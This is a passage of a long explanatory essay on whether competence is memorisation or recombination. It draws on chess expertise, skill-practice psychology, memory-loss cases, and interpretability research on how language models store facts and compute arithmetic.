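This is good evidence against exact lookup, even in a model that is now old. It depends on skills occurring independently, which the researchers checked only for pairs, and on their collection being representative of GPT-4's training data, which OpenAI had not released. The similar-case reading also remains partly plausible, because a model may have seen four of the five skills together. The prompt defined each skill and gave an example, so GPT-4 was given all the pieces, but it still had to find a situation in which they fitted together. Its falling scores suggest that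 this gets harder as the number of skills grows.

### New pictures from memorised patches

Researchers can rarely trace how a network combines its pieces, but Kamb and Ganguli (2024) did so for some image generators in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*. Like Pham, they studied diffusion models, which turn noise into pictures. They first show why a perfectly trained diffusion model could produce only copies of its training images.

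At each step, such a model would estimate how likely it is that the current noisy picture came from each of its training images. It would then move the picture towards those images, giving more weight to the more likely ones, much like the forager's comparison of mushrooms. As the picture gets closer to one training image, that image becomes more likely and gets more weight, until the picture becomes a copy of it. Anything original that a real model makes must therefore come from a failure to learn exactly what its training rewards.

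When a convolutional network updates a pixel, it takes into account only a small area around it. The network therefore estimates each area separately, and different areas can move towards different training images. One patch of a face may come from one photograph and a distant patch from another. Because the network treats all positions alike, a patch can also end up somewhere other than where it was in the original. Nearby patches have to agree because they overlap, so the resulting mosaic looks right locally but matches no stored image.

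A model that treated all positions alike but looked at the whole picture could only produce shifted copies of its training images. Limiting the model to small areas allows it to mix patches from different images. The number of possible mosaics grows exponentially with the number of patches, just as the number of chains grows with their length.

Kamb and Ganguli turned this account into formulas that produce images directly from the training set, without training a network. They adjusted only the size of the area at each step, and compared their images with those of trained networks that started from the same noise. On four collections of small images, the median *r*² for the best-matched type of network was between 0.94 and 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match. This is unusually strong support for the recombination reading, because the theory predicts individual new pictures, not just how often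 the networks produce them.

The theory also explains why image generators sometimes draw people with the wrong number of limbs. Late in the process, each area is too small to include the rest of the body, so the network cannot check the number of limbs. Column addition avoids this kind of mistake because the carry takes information from one column to the next. Networks with attention can combine information from distant parts of a picture, and the theory predicts their images less well, with a median *r*² of about 0.77 on one collection. Kamb and Ganguli suggest that attention helps to turn mosaics of patches into coherent objects. Their theory therefore explains less about larger image generators that rely on attention.

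### Many programs or a deep search

In his conversation with Patel, Chollet described language models as stores of small programs, meaning general methods such as the steps for solving a type of equation. In his account, when a model is given a familiar kind of problem, it fetches the right program and fills in the new values. One of Patel's examples was to work out how many pupils in a class of 30 are some other age if a fifth are 12, a third are 13 and a tenth are 11. A model that has stored the method can find the answer, 11, without having stored the answer itself. Chollet counts this as memorisation and contrasts it with putting together a new program for a problem that no stored one fits.

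Chollet places AI systems on a spectrum according to how they combine stored pieces. At one end, a search program might have only 100 to 200 basic operations but try long, complicated combinations. At the other end, a language model has millions of building blocks but combines them only in shallow ways. He had in mind a model that its developer, Jack Cole, trained further on each new problem. Chollet considers the two methods the same in kind and expects the best results somewhere between them. The ways to add listed in the table form a similar spectrum, from 8 entries and many steps to 2 × 10²⁰ entries and few steps.

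A system that stores only a few pieces may have to search a huge number of combinations. With 150 operations, there are about 76 billion chains of five and nearly 6 × 10²¹ chains of ten, so it is impossible to store every chain and very hard to find the right one. A pupil adding numbers avoids this search because the rule determines each step. A system that has no rule yet needs some idea of where to look, and Chollet proposes using a neural network to supply it. He says that people also search when they play chess or prove a theorem, but that their experience of earlier games or proofs guides them. So even on Chollet's account, dealing with new problems depends heavily on memory.

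Patel replied that enough scale might close the gap. He asked why creativity could not simply be interpolation, or filling in between known examples, in a space with more dimensions. Scientists, he said, also try existing ideas in slightly different arrangements. He also objected to Chollet's wording, because nobody says that a child who can solve any algebra problem has memorised algebra, so it seems unfair to say it of a model that can do the same.

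Chollet conceded that interpolation can be creative, that people always mix reasoning with recall, and that models generalise somewhat, because they must compress what they learn into reusable parts. He even agreed that memory could automate almost anything if the world never changed. But the world does change, and he argued that nobody can train a system in advance on everything it will meet. He also thought that a neural network trained in the usual way could only generalise locally, so broader generalisation would need a deeper search.

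*On the Dwarkesh/Chollet Podcast, and the cruxes of scaling to AGI*, whose writer sides with Chollet, identifies this view of the world as the main source of the disagreement. If Chollet thought life were more predictable, he would expect much more from scale. The essay also criticises Patel for assuming that enough interpolation amounts to intelligence, which is the point in dispute.

Chollet's position has a similar weakness. Patel mentioned that Google's Gemini 1.5 could translate a language with fewer than 200 living speakers after reading a grammar book and a dictionary. Chollet replied that the model had probably found a suitable template in its vast training data. He may be right, but his explanation is as hard to refute as the lookup table theory of language models.

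The addition table suggests that Patel's hope is reasonable if larger models are better at learning rules and applying them repeatedly, because they can then handle far more cases without storing many more pieces. If larger models only hold larger pieces, scale is a very inefficient way to avoid taking more steps, since handling twice as many digits at once roughly squares the size of the table. Patel cited networks that first memorise a set of sums and later, with more training, learn a method that works for new ones. Chollet accepted the example but called it memorisation plus a pressure towards simplicity.

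Patel's more optimistic friends did not expect scale alone to be enough. They also wanted to reward models for chains of reasoning that ended in correct answers. They thought this would be fairly easy to add, but Chollet called it the hard part. Developers have since trained many language models in much this way. These models can write down intermediate results and build on them, as a Turing machine does with its tape, so they can take many more steps without storing larger pieces.

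## How much of human skill is memory

Psychologists were testing the idea that past games guide a chess player's thinking long before Chollet proposed it. In the 1940s Adriaan de Groot compared masters with weaker players and found that the masters considered about as many moves and looked about as far ahead, but the moves they considered were better. Masters were also remarkably good at setting up a position from memory after seeing it for a few seconds, which chess doesn't require.

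### Patterns on a chessboard

In *Perception in Chess* (1973), Chase and Simon repeated the memory test with a master, a good club player and a beginner. Each player looked at a position for five seconds and then rebuilt it on an empty board. Some positions came from the middle of real games, with about 25 pieces, and others had the same pieces scattered at random. They later added real positions with no exchange of pieces under way, because the master had complained that he couldn't make sense of a position in the middle of an exchange.

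| Player | Real positions, pieces right | Real positions with no exchange, share right | Random positions, pieces right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Master | 16 | 81% | 2 |
| Club player | 8 | 49% | 2.5 |
| Beginner | 4 | 33% | 3 |

The random positions show that the master did not simply have a better memory. Chase and Simon proposed that everyone can keep only a handful of items in mind for a few seconds, but that an item can be a single pawn for a beginner and a familiar group of pieces, or chunk, for a master. They identified the chunks by timing the players, who put pieces down in bursts separated by pauses of more than two seconds. Over three-quarters of the master's chunks were of three common types, including pawn chains and castled kings with their defenders. In middle-game positions, his first chunk averaged 3.8 pieces and the beginner's averaged 2.4. He also recalled more chunks than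 the other players, which the theory had not predicted.

The master recognised four of the nine added positions. He placed 83% of the pieces correctly in those and 79% in the other five, so having seen a position before hardly helped him. This counts against the exact-lookup reading and fits the recombination reading well, since he rebuilt unfamiliar positions from groups of pieces he knew.

According to Gobet and Simon in *Five Seconds or Sixty?*, Chase and Simon first estimated that an expert stores about 50,000 chunks. Gobet and Simon's own computer model of chess memory used as many as 300,000, and they assumed that learning each new chunk takes eight seconds. At that rate, learning 300,000 chunks takes about 670 hours, a small part of the 10,000 hours of practice that Simon and Chase thought a high level of skill requires. One person can therefore learn this many chunks in a few years,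 whereas nobody could build a table of all 10⁴⁴ legal positions.

Later work corrected the original result by showing that stronger players do remember random positions slightly better. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, collected 13 experiments with random positions and found that the strongest players beat the weakest in all of them except Chase and Simon's own. A player rated 400 points higher than an opponent, enough to score about ten points for every one the opponent scores, recalls roughly one more piece from a random position and five more from a real one. Gobet and Simon explain that someone who knows more chunks will more often find one that has turned up by chance. Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, found the same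 kind of advantage in other fields.

The second correction concerns the size of the chunks. Masters can remember several boards shown one after another, which is more than a few small chunks could hold. Gobet and Simon therefore propose that some chunks grow into templates. A template specifies where perhaps a dozen pieces usually stand in a familiar kind of position and leaves slots for the details that vary. A player can fill a slot in about a quarter of a second. Since one template fits many positions, it is closer to a rule with variables than to a record of a single case.

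Playing a position well also takes more than remembering it. In *Recall of Briefly Presented Chess Positions and Its Relation to Chess Skill*, the size of a player's largest chunks accounted for 22% of the differences in rating among 25 players. Masters do rely on memorised moves in the opening, about 100,000 of them by one estimate. After that, they use stored patterns to find moves worth considering, but they still have to work out what those moves lead to.

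### Practice with the alphabet

Many everyday tasks repeat exactly, unlike middle-game chess positions, which players rarely meet twice. Logan (1988), in *Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization*, argues that practice at such tasks replaces calculation with retrieval from memory. In Logan's theory, a beginner has a slow method that works, such as counting on their fingers, and stores a separate memory each time they solve a problem. When the problem comes up again, all these memories race against the slow method, and the person gives whichever answer arrives first.

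The theory explains why practice helps less and less. Suppose that each memory takes a random time to arrive, and that the times follow an exponential distribution with an average of one second. The fastest of *N* memories then takes 1/*N* seconds on average, so a second memory saves half a second but the tenth saves only about a hundredth. For a wide range of distributions, Logan shows that the time to answer falls as a power of the number of trials:

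time = *a* + *b* × *N*^(−*c*).

Here *a* is the time that no amount of practice can remove, *b* is the time that practice can save, and *c* sets how quickly it does so.

Logan tested this by asking people whether equations such as A + 2 = C were true. At first they counted through the alphabet, and each extra step added 400 to 500 milliseconds. Over twelve sessions they practised with ten letters, either A to J or K to T, and saw each problem 72 times. For true equations that added 2, the best-fitting curve for response time was 384 + 2,052 × *N*^(−0.317) milliseconds, where *N* is the trial number for each problem. On this curve, response time falls from 2.4 seconds on the first trial to 1.4 on the tenth and 0.9 on the last.

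In a thirteenth session, people switched to the ten letters they had not practised. They became much slower, and each extra step again took about 400 milliseconds. Logan concludes that they had learned answers to particular problems rather than getting better at counting. If so, this is the clearest human case for the exact-lookup reading. It also shows the limits of lookup, because people still needed the counting method to answer the new problems.

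But a person who had only become faster at reciting A to O would also slow down at new letters, so the thirteenth session does not rule out faster counting. *Scrutinizing Patterns of Solution Times in Alphabet-arithmetic Tasks*, by Thevenot, Dewi and colleagues, followed 19 students through 25 practice sessions. By the end, each extra step added 108 milliseconds across all problems, but 217 milliseconds when the problems that added 5 were excluded. The students had become unusually fast at those problems, probably because some had deliberately memorised them. People can recite the alphabet at about 115 milliseconds a letter, so 217 milliseconds is ample time to count each step. Six students showed no sign of memorising anything. Thevenot and colleagues conclude that practice speeds up counting and does not replace it.

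Their result makes Logan's account doubtful for counting, but other tasks give retrieval better support. Rickard (1997), in *Bending the Power Law*, invented an operation in which people solved 4 # 17 by subtracting 4 from 17, adding 1, and adding the result to 17 to get 31. After meeting a problem about sixty times, people relied entirely on recalling its answer, and what they had learned was highly specific to the problems they had practised. Rickard disagrees with Logan that calculation and recall race each other. The power law failed for the data as a whole but held separately for calculated and recalled answers, which suggests that people choose one method at the start of each trial.

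Another test is to reverse the question. A person who remembers that D + 3 is G should be able to go from G back to D, but practice at counting forwards is little help in counting backwards. Anderson, Fincham and Douglass (1997) describe an experiment in which people who had practised only a few such sums were also quick to answer the reversed ones. So a learner who repeatedly meets the same few problems seems to store the answers.

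The dispute extends to simple addition. Six-year-olds take about 400 milliseconds longer for each unit in the smaller number, while adults take only about 20 milliseconds longer. Psychologists long took this to mean that adults recall the answers, but *Are small additions solved by direct retrieval from memory* (Thevenot and Barrouillet, 2020) defends the possibility that adults count very fast without noticing. Adults may therefore follow a procedure even for 3 + 2, although most researchers agree that they usually recall their times tables.

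### The skill of having new ideas

None of these tasks requires originality. But Skycak counts even the graduate student's skill at research as memory, and describes having a new idea as searching through combinations of remembered pieces. In his view, people who can use what they know in unfamiliar settings have a memory of it with a more general structure, and "memorising without understanding" means having stored too little.

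Some evidence suggests that originality depends on knowledge of a field. *Mathematical expertise* (Meier, Gross and colleagues, 2023) compared 115 experts in mathematics with 109 novices of similar age and education. The experts were better at remembering mathematical material if it was arranged in a meaningful way, as chess masters are with positions from real games. They were also more creative in mathematics, but not in general. The recombination reading predicts this if mathematicians draw on pieces of mathematics they know, but the result doesn't prove it, because people with a talent for mathematical ideas may be more likely to become mathematicians.

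Skycak's wider claim belongs to the all-learning reading, and evidence of this kind can't test it. Two students may work through the same fifty solved problems, but only the first can then solve a new type of problem. Skycak would say that the first student's memories have a more general structure. That may be true, but it restates the difference without explaining how the first student came to see what the problems had in common, which a teacher would want to know.

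### Fluid and crystallised intelligence

Psychologists have long distinguished two abilities, which Raymond Cattell named fluid and crystallised intelligence in the 1940s. *Does Far Transfer Exist?* defines fluid intelligence as the ability to solve new problems, and what Cattell called crystallised intelligence as the ability to use knowledge gained through experience. A common test of fluid intelligence shows a grid of abstract shapes with one missing and asks which shape completes the pattern. Vocabulary tests measure crystallised intelligence. Fluid ability usually begins to decline in early adulthood, while vocabulary holds up into the sixties or later. If competence were only a matter of accumulated experience, the two should not decline at such different ages.

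One reply is that fluid reasoning depends on memory too, in the form of working memory, which holds and handles information for a short time. In 2005, Michael Kane, David Hambrick and Andrew Conway reanalysed 14 data sets from more than 3,100 young adults and found a median correlation of 0.72 between working memory and fluid reasoning. Squaring this gives about 0.5, so people's differences in working memory account for roughly half of their differences in fluid reasoning. Hagemann, Ihmels and colleagues (2023) went beyond correlations by giving people secondary tasks to occupy their working memory, and reached the conclusion stated in their title, *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity*.

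Even a perfect correlation with working memory would not support the claim that enough stored experience produces competence. Working memory, like the tape of Turing's machine, holds the work in progress. Someone with a large working memory can keep more of a new problem in view, but has not necessarily stored more old problems. A larger working memory also doesn't seem to help much with originality. Gong, Miao and colleagues (2023) combined earlier studies in *A Positive Association between Working Memory Capacity and Human Creativity* and found a correlation below 0.1, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation in creativity.

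A better reply is that people learn some of what fluid tests measure. Patricia Carpenter, Marcel Just and Peter Shell showed in 1990 that most puzzles in a difficult version of the grid test combine five kinds of rule, such as a shape that grows steadily along each row. A person who already knows to look for such rules has a great advantage. Scores on these tests also rose sharply during the twentieth century. James Flynn reported that Dutch men called up for military service in 1982 scored about 20 IQ points higher than those called up in 1952. Genes can't have changed that much in thirty years, so the men's upbringing, schooling or surroundings must have made the difference. Fluid tests are therefore a poor measure of reasoning untouched by experience. But the people taking them still have to discover which rules apply and keep track of several at once, so the tests support the recombination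 reading, not exact lookup.

Chess skill involves both general ability and stored experience. Chess players score about half a standard deviation above other people on tests of general ability, according to *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, and stronger players do better on tests of fluid intelligence, working memory and acquired knowledge. The correlations are modest, at around 0.24 in a 2016 review by Alexander Burgoyne and colleagues, so each ability accounts for only about 6% of the differences in chess skill. Training in chess, music or working memory tasks does not seem to improve general ability, which suggests that what experts store is mostly useful in their own field.

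### Reasoning after memory loss

In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville removed parts of both temporal lobes from the brain of Henry Molaison, a 27-year-old with severe epilepsy known to researchers as H.M. Afterwards, Molaison could form almost no lasting memories of facts or events, and he forgot conversations soon after his attention moved on. Yet he scored 112 on an intelligence test two years after the operation, compared with 104 before it.

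The psychologist Brenda Milner once asked Molaison to remember the number 584. Fifteen minutes later he was still repeating it, and he explained his method: the digits add up to 17, taking away the 8 leaves 9, and 9 splits into 5 and 4. About a minute later, he had forgotten the number, the method and that anyone had given him a number.

Molaison's case shows that a person can reason without storing new experiences, but he still had what he had learned before the operation, including language, arithmetic and most of his childhood memories. His trick with 584 combined old knowledge in a new way, which fits the recombination reading. He could also learn some new skills, such as tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror. He became good at this over three days, although each day he believed he had never tried it before. His intelligence score did not reflect his inability to live alone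 or hold a job that required him to learn new facts. Skycak similarly compares language models to a well-read, highly skilled intern with dementia.

People with semantic dementia have nearly the opposite problem. They gradually lose their knowledge of words and objects, but often remember what happened yesterday. John Hodges and colleagues described five such patients in 1992 and found that their ability to solve problems without words was largely intact. This partly answers the objection that Molaison still had his old memories, since these patients were losing a large share of theirs, but they could still have kept procedures learned earlier in life. Neither case shows how well someone could reason with nothing stored in memory.

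### Exceptional recall

Some people remember far more than others without reasoning any better. Training can produce an extreme memory. William Chase and Anders Ericsson had a student known as S.F. practise remembering strings of digits, and over about 230 hours his limit rose from 7 digits to nearly 80. S.F. was a keen runner, and he remembered many groups of digits as race times. When the experimenters switched to letters, he could remember only about six. He had learned to use knowledge he already had, but his general capacity had not grown. This fits Skycak's suggestion that what looks like a larger working memory is long-term memory that has become effortless to use.

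The Russian psychologist Alexander Luria studied a man called S., who could recall long lists many years after hearing them. Luria once gave S. a table whose rows ran 1234, 2345, 3456 and 4567. S. memorised it as a picture, digit by digit, and did not notice the pattern. He had stored every digit, although Skycak's account implies that he stored too little. He lacked a shorter description of the table, which would also have let him work out the next row.

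Kim Peek, an American savant, reportedly knew about 9,000 books by heart and had an IQ of 87. When his father asked him to lower his voice in a restaurant, he slid down in his chair. Knowing that many books had not given him an ordinary grasp of figures of speech. But Peek was born without the main bundle of fibres that connects the two halves of the brain, so his difficulties may have had causes unrelated to how he used his memory. S. and Peek are also rare cases, and other people with unusually good memories reason perfectly well. Still, the two men show that storing a great deal of accurate detail is not enough for general competence. A defender of memory can still say that they stored the wrong things, such as the digits and not the rule. On the recombination reading, that is a real explanation because it identifies which pieces were missing.

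## What language models store and what they compute

Psychologists have to infer what people have stored in memory from their behaviour. Researchers can examine a language model more directly, because they can read and change its parameters and, for some models, search the training data. They have used this access to measure how much a model can memorise and to look for the parts that retrieve answers and the parts that compute them.

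### Measuring capacity in bits per parameter

Morris and colleagues measured capacity by training models on strings of 64 random tokens, each drawn from 2,048 possibilities. Specifying one of 2,048 tokens takes 11 bits, so a string contains 64 × 11 = 704 bits. No string helps to predict another, so a model can beat chance only by memorising.

If a model gives the correct token a probability of *p*, encoding that token takes −log₂ *p* bits. Each string takes 704 bits with a model that gives every possible token equal probability, and almost none with a model that has memorised the string. The amount memorised is the total number of bits saved across all the strings. As Morris and colleagues added strings, this total rose and then levelled off. For a model with 6.86 million parameters, it levelled off at about 25 million bits, enough for roughly 36,000 strings. Across models with 100,000 to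 20 million parameters, the limit was about 3.6 bits per parameter.

Each parameter took up 16 bits in these models. Doubling the precision to 32 bits raised the average capacity only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter. These figures are lower bounds, since training may not find the most efficient way to memorise.

If the same rate holds for the much larger 2024 model with 8 billion parameters, it can memorise about 29 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. It was trained on 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per parameter, which leaves about 0.002 bits of capacity per token. Shieber's estimate of five bits per English word implies three or four bits per token. The model could therefore store only about one part in two thousand of its training text word for word, even if it stored nothing else.

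Other measurements give lower capacities, and the figure depends on what a model has to memorise and how often that material appears in training. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) reports 2 bits per parameter for models that see each fact a thousand times. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which the paper estimates is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) adapts Morris and colleagues' method to random labels and gets about 0.8 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a huge public database, would take about a trillion parameters and a hundred passes through the data.

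Language models memorise some passages word for word, especially ones that occur many times in the training data. They can also reproduce passages they haven't memorised. Morris and colleagues removed duplicates from a collection of real text, trained models on it, and gave them the first 32 tokens of each passage to continue. Models with very small training sets could complete every training passage exactly. Models with large training sets completed training passages no more often than passages they had never seen, and the passages they did complete were easy to predict.

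### What fact lookup looks like

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a long list of numbers for each token and updates it in a series of layers. In each layer, attention copies information from one token to another. Then thousands of units called neurons each respond to some pattern in the list and add to its numbers. After the last layer, the model turns the final list into a score for every possible next token.

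In 2023 a team at Google DeepMind tried to find out how the language model Pythia 2.8B recalls which sport an athlete plays. They traced the lookup for 1,500 athletes to five layers with about 50,000 neurons, but could not break it down into meaningful steps. The researchers came to think they should have expected this. Knowing that LeBron James plays for the Los Angeles Lakers is little help in working out which team Donovan Mitchell plays for. The steps between a name and its answer can't represent a general pattern if none connects the two.

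They suggest treating each neuron as its own lookup table. A neuron might produce 3 for LeBron James, 1 for Aaron Judge, and some number for every other athlete. Training adjusts the tables until their sum favours the right sport, so no single neuron needs to hold the answer. A network can therefore act as a lookup table without having a separate cell for each athlete.

Any neuron can be described as a table in this way if the list of possible inputs is finite, even in a network that generalises. In an image classifier, for example, a neuron's table might have high values for every picture with a vertical edge on the left. "Responds to a vertical edge on the left" is a shorter description that also covers new pictures. The team found no such description for the athletes, apart from slight hints that some names give about the sport. We would expect this result if the model simply stores these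 facts, though it doesn't prove that no shorter description exists.

### A network that stopped memorising

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a much smaller network that first memorised answers and later formed a general method. It learned modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a clock numbered from 0 to 112, 55 + 71 = 126 wraps round to 13. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) stresses that the network was trained only on examples, without being given the rule.

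There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions, and the researchers kept some back for testing. The network soon answered all its training questions correctly but did badly on the test questions. After much more training on the same examples, its test accuracy rose suddenly. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

By examining the trained network, Nanda and colleagues worked out its method, which *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* describes as combining rotations. If a full circle has 113 equal steps, each step is about 3.19 degrees. The number 55 is then a turn of 175.2 degrees and 71 is a turn of 226.2 degrees. Together they make 401.4 degrees, which ends at the same point as 41.4 degrees, or 13 steps. The network combines the turns with trigonometric identities such as

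cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*.

It then scores each possible answer by how closely that answer's turn matches the total. With steps this small, 14 would score almost as well as 13, so the network also uses larger steps. If each step is 40 times as big, 13 and 14 are about 127 degrees apart. The network adds up the scores for several step sizes, which gives the right answer a clearly higher total than the others.

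Each step size corresponds to a frequency in the network's internal activity, so the researchers could test the general method and the memorised solution separately. They measured the network's performance with only the frequencies that the general method uses, and again with only those frequencies removed. Both measures changed steadily before the test accuracy jumped, which means the general method was already forming while the network still seemed only to be memorising.

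*Clustering and Alignment* (2024) lists memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup as the three phases of this process. A circuit is a group of network parts that carry out a task together. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), the jump comes during cleanup because noise from the memorised solution spoils the general method's answers until training removes that solution.

Training removes the memorising circuit because of weight decay, a constant pressure to make parameters smaller. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes Varma and colleagues' explanation, in which the memorising and general circuits compete and weight decay favours the more efficient one. Memorising needs more capacity with every extra example, while the general rotation method needs the same amount however many examples there are. The explanation predicted that a network that had already found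 the general method would go back to memorising if its training continued on too few examples, and experiments confirmed this.

This is the clearest known case of a network replacing stored answers with a method. But the task has only 12,769 questions, and the method works only on a clock with 113 numbers. *Clustering and Alignment* describes a second method, nicknamed "Pizza", that some networks learn for the same task, so you can't tell from perfect answers which method a network uses.

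### Arithmetic from many narrow rules

Large language models trained on ordinary text seem to do arithmetic quite differently. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) mainly studied an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, which treats each whole number up to 1,000 as a single token. In their tests, the model had to answer problems such as 226 − 68 without writing down any steps.

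To find which parts of the model were responsible for its answers, the researchers replaced one part's activity with its activity on a different problem and checked how much the answer changed. The parts they found accounted for 96% of the model's performance. In each of the later layers, about 200 neurons, or 1.5% of the layer's total, were enough.

Many of these neurons followed narrow rules. One responded to subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and raised the score of every number in that range. Suppose another neuron raises the scores of numbers that end in 8, and a third raises the scores of numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158, the answer to 226 − 68, fits all three rules, although none of the neurons has stored that answer. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to rules like these.

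They then switched off all the neurons that followed a particular rule. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 points from 95% on problems where the rule applied, and generally fell less on other problems. Several rules contribute to each answer, so accuracy didn't drop to zero. In another model, Pythia-6.9B, switching off just 25 neurons per layer, chosen because their rules applied to the problem, made nearly all the answers wrong.

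The rules also help explain the model's mistakes. Problems it got wrong had at least as many matching neurons as problems it got right, but those neurons boosted the correct answer slightly less. In Pythia-6.9B, the rules built up gradually during training, with no sign of the sudden change seen in modular addition.

Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and place it between memorisation and a true algorithm. Whole numbers up to 1,000 allow about half a million subtractions without a negative result, so 3,200 neurons do far more than store one answer each. But the column subtraction pupils learn works for numbers of any length, whereas a rule for results between 150 and 180 is useless outside that range. The researchers note that a model that reads numbers digit by digit might work differently.

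### Removing what a model has memorised

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tried to remove memorised text from OLMo-2 7B, a model with public training data, and see what else it lost.

Merullo and colleagues' method relies on how sensitive a model is to small changes in its parameters. Changing a combination of parameters that the model uses for many kinds of text makes its predictions worse on average, while changing one that it uses for only a single memorised passage hardly affects the average. They ranked the combinations by their average effect and removed the low-ranked ones from three of the model's 32 layers.

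Before the edit, the model could recite 99.9% of a set of memorised training passages, continuing each one for 48 tokens without a mistake. Afterwards it could recite 3.4%. Other abilities suffered to very different degrees:

| Task | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
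| Mathematics with a lot of arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

Merullo and colleagues searched for settings that suppressed recitation without doing too much general damage, so the loss of memorised text is partly a product of the method. It is more informative that performance also fell on arithmetic and factual recall, but not on logic. Recall of common facts, such as a country's largest city, was almost unchanged, but accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78%.

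In one problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model wrote out the same steps as the original and correctly calculated 80 and 160, but then added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. The edit had damaged the model's addition but not its plan for solving the problem.

This doesn't show that the model had memorised its sums. The edit removes whatever has a narrow use, which would include a precise circuit used only for addition. Merullo and colleagues accept that the model may have had such a circuit, and their results would also fit the narrow rules that Nikankin and colleagues found.

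They also edited an image classifier that they had trained with random labels on 10% of its pictures. The edit reduced how often it repeated those labels from 82% to 3.5%, and raised its accuracy on new pictures from 67% to 72%. Feldman and Zhang, by contrast, had found that memorised photographs helped a network classify new ones. The results probably differ because a random label teaches a network nothing about other pictures, whereas the correct label of an unusual photograph may also apply to similar ones.

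### Tracing answers back to documents

Researchers can also estimate which training documents contributed to an answer without changing the model. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) did this in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* for two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. For each of 5 million documents, they estimated how the probability of the model's answer would change if the document had counted for slightly more in training. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as which mountain is the tallest, and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as (7 − 4) × 7 or the slope of a line through two points.

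The 500 most influential documents contained the answer to 55% of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one. For the mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, answers to individual steps appeared somewhere in the 5 million documents but not in the most influential ones, so missing answers don't fully explain the low figures.

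The influential documents often showed a method instead. For each of the 20 slope questions, the larger model's 100 most influential documents included some that explained how to calculate a slope in code or mathematical notation. Documents that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to others with different numbers, whereas the answers to most factual questions depended on different documents. This supports the recombination reading, because the models seem to have stored a procedure that they can apply to new numbers.

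The documents were a sample of about 2.5 billion tokens from the training data, so the models might have relied on rare documents outside the sample that contained the answers. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely, partly because the influential documents were so relevant. Questions that only looked like the mathematical ones also mostly did not produce the same pattern. The researchers do not deny that models sometimes retrieve answers, particularly to test questions that occur often in training data.

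Ruis and colleagues could be right about whole written solutions even if, as Nikankin and colleagues found, models do single sums by narrow rules. In the sheep problem, for example, a model may use a general procedure to choose the steps and narrow rules to calculate each one, much like Levesque's short book of sums.

*Procedural Pretraining* (2026) gives further evidence that procedures are partly separate from facts. Training models on abstract procedural data before any ordinary text, code or mathematics improved their later learning.

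### One direction for recall and reasoning

Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a general difference between a model's internal state when it recalls and when it reasons. They gave models from four families, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, questions that mostly need reasoning and questions that mostly need recall. In each layer, the model's internal state is a list of numbers. They averaged these lists over each group of questions and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction in which the state shifts when a question calls for reasoning.

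The language model GPT-4o rated how much reasoning each question needed, and its ratings correlated strongly with how far the question moved a model's state in the reasoning direction (0.84 and 0.75 in two of the models). Programming problems, which need both recall and reasoning, fell near the boundary, so the difference seems to be one of degree. Hong and colleagues also improved the models' answers by pushing their states towards reasoning on reasoning questions and towards recall on recall questions. This suggests that the direction affects the answers, although the researchers had to know the type of each question and adjust the strength of the push beforehand.

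Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, tested whether such a direction stays the same after further training. Nabi used a much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, with 200 mathematical problems and 200 factual questions of similar length. A single direction separated the two groups with 99.75% accuracy. In a version of the model trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, a different direction separated them almost perfectly. The average cosine between the old and new directions was 0.45, which corresponds to an angle of about 63 degrees.

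A simple classifier that looked only at the words in the questions also sorted them with 96% accuracy, so the direction may partly reflect whether a question sounds like mathematics or trivia. Hong and colleagues' questions covered more subjects and more than one language, which makes this explanation less likely for their models but doesn't rule it out. Nabi did not try to change the model's answers, so the result doesn't contradict Hong and colleagues' experiments with pushing. It does show that researchers can't assume that a "reasoning direction" will still work after more training.

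### Adding a lookup store

An ordinary transformer may need several early layers just to recognise that a few tokens form a familiar name. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, added a component called Engram that looks up such phrases instead. The researchers work at Peking University and DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. Engram works as follows:

1. It takes the last few tokens and ignores minor differences such as capital letters.
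2. A fixed formula turns them into addresses in a large table. Each address holds a list of numbers that the model learned in training.
3. A gate compares these lists with the model's current state, which reflects the passage so far, and multiplies them by a number between 0 and 1. If a phrase means something else in this context, the number should be close to 0.
4. The model adds the result to its current state and continues with its usual layers.

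This table is part of the network, unlike the external text stores that other researchers have attached to language models. Cheng and colleagues compared a model with the table to a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many groups of neurons but uses only a few for each token. Both models had 27 billion parameters and did the same amount of computation.

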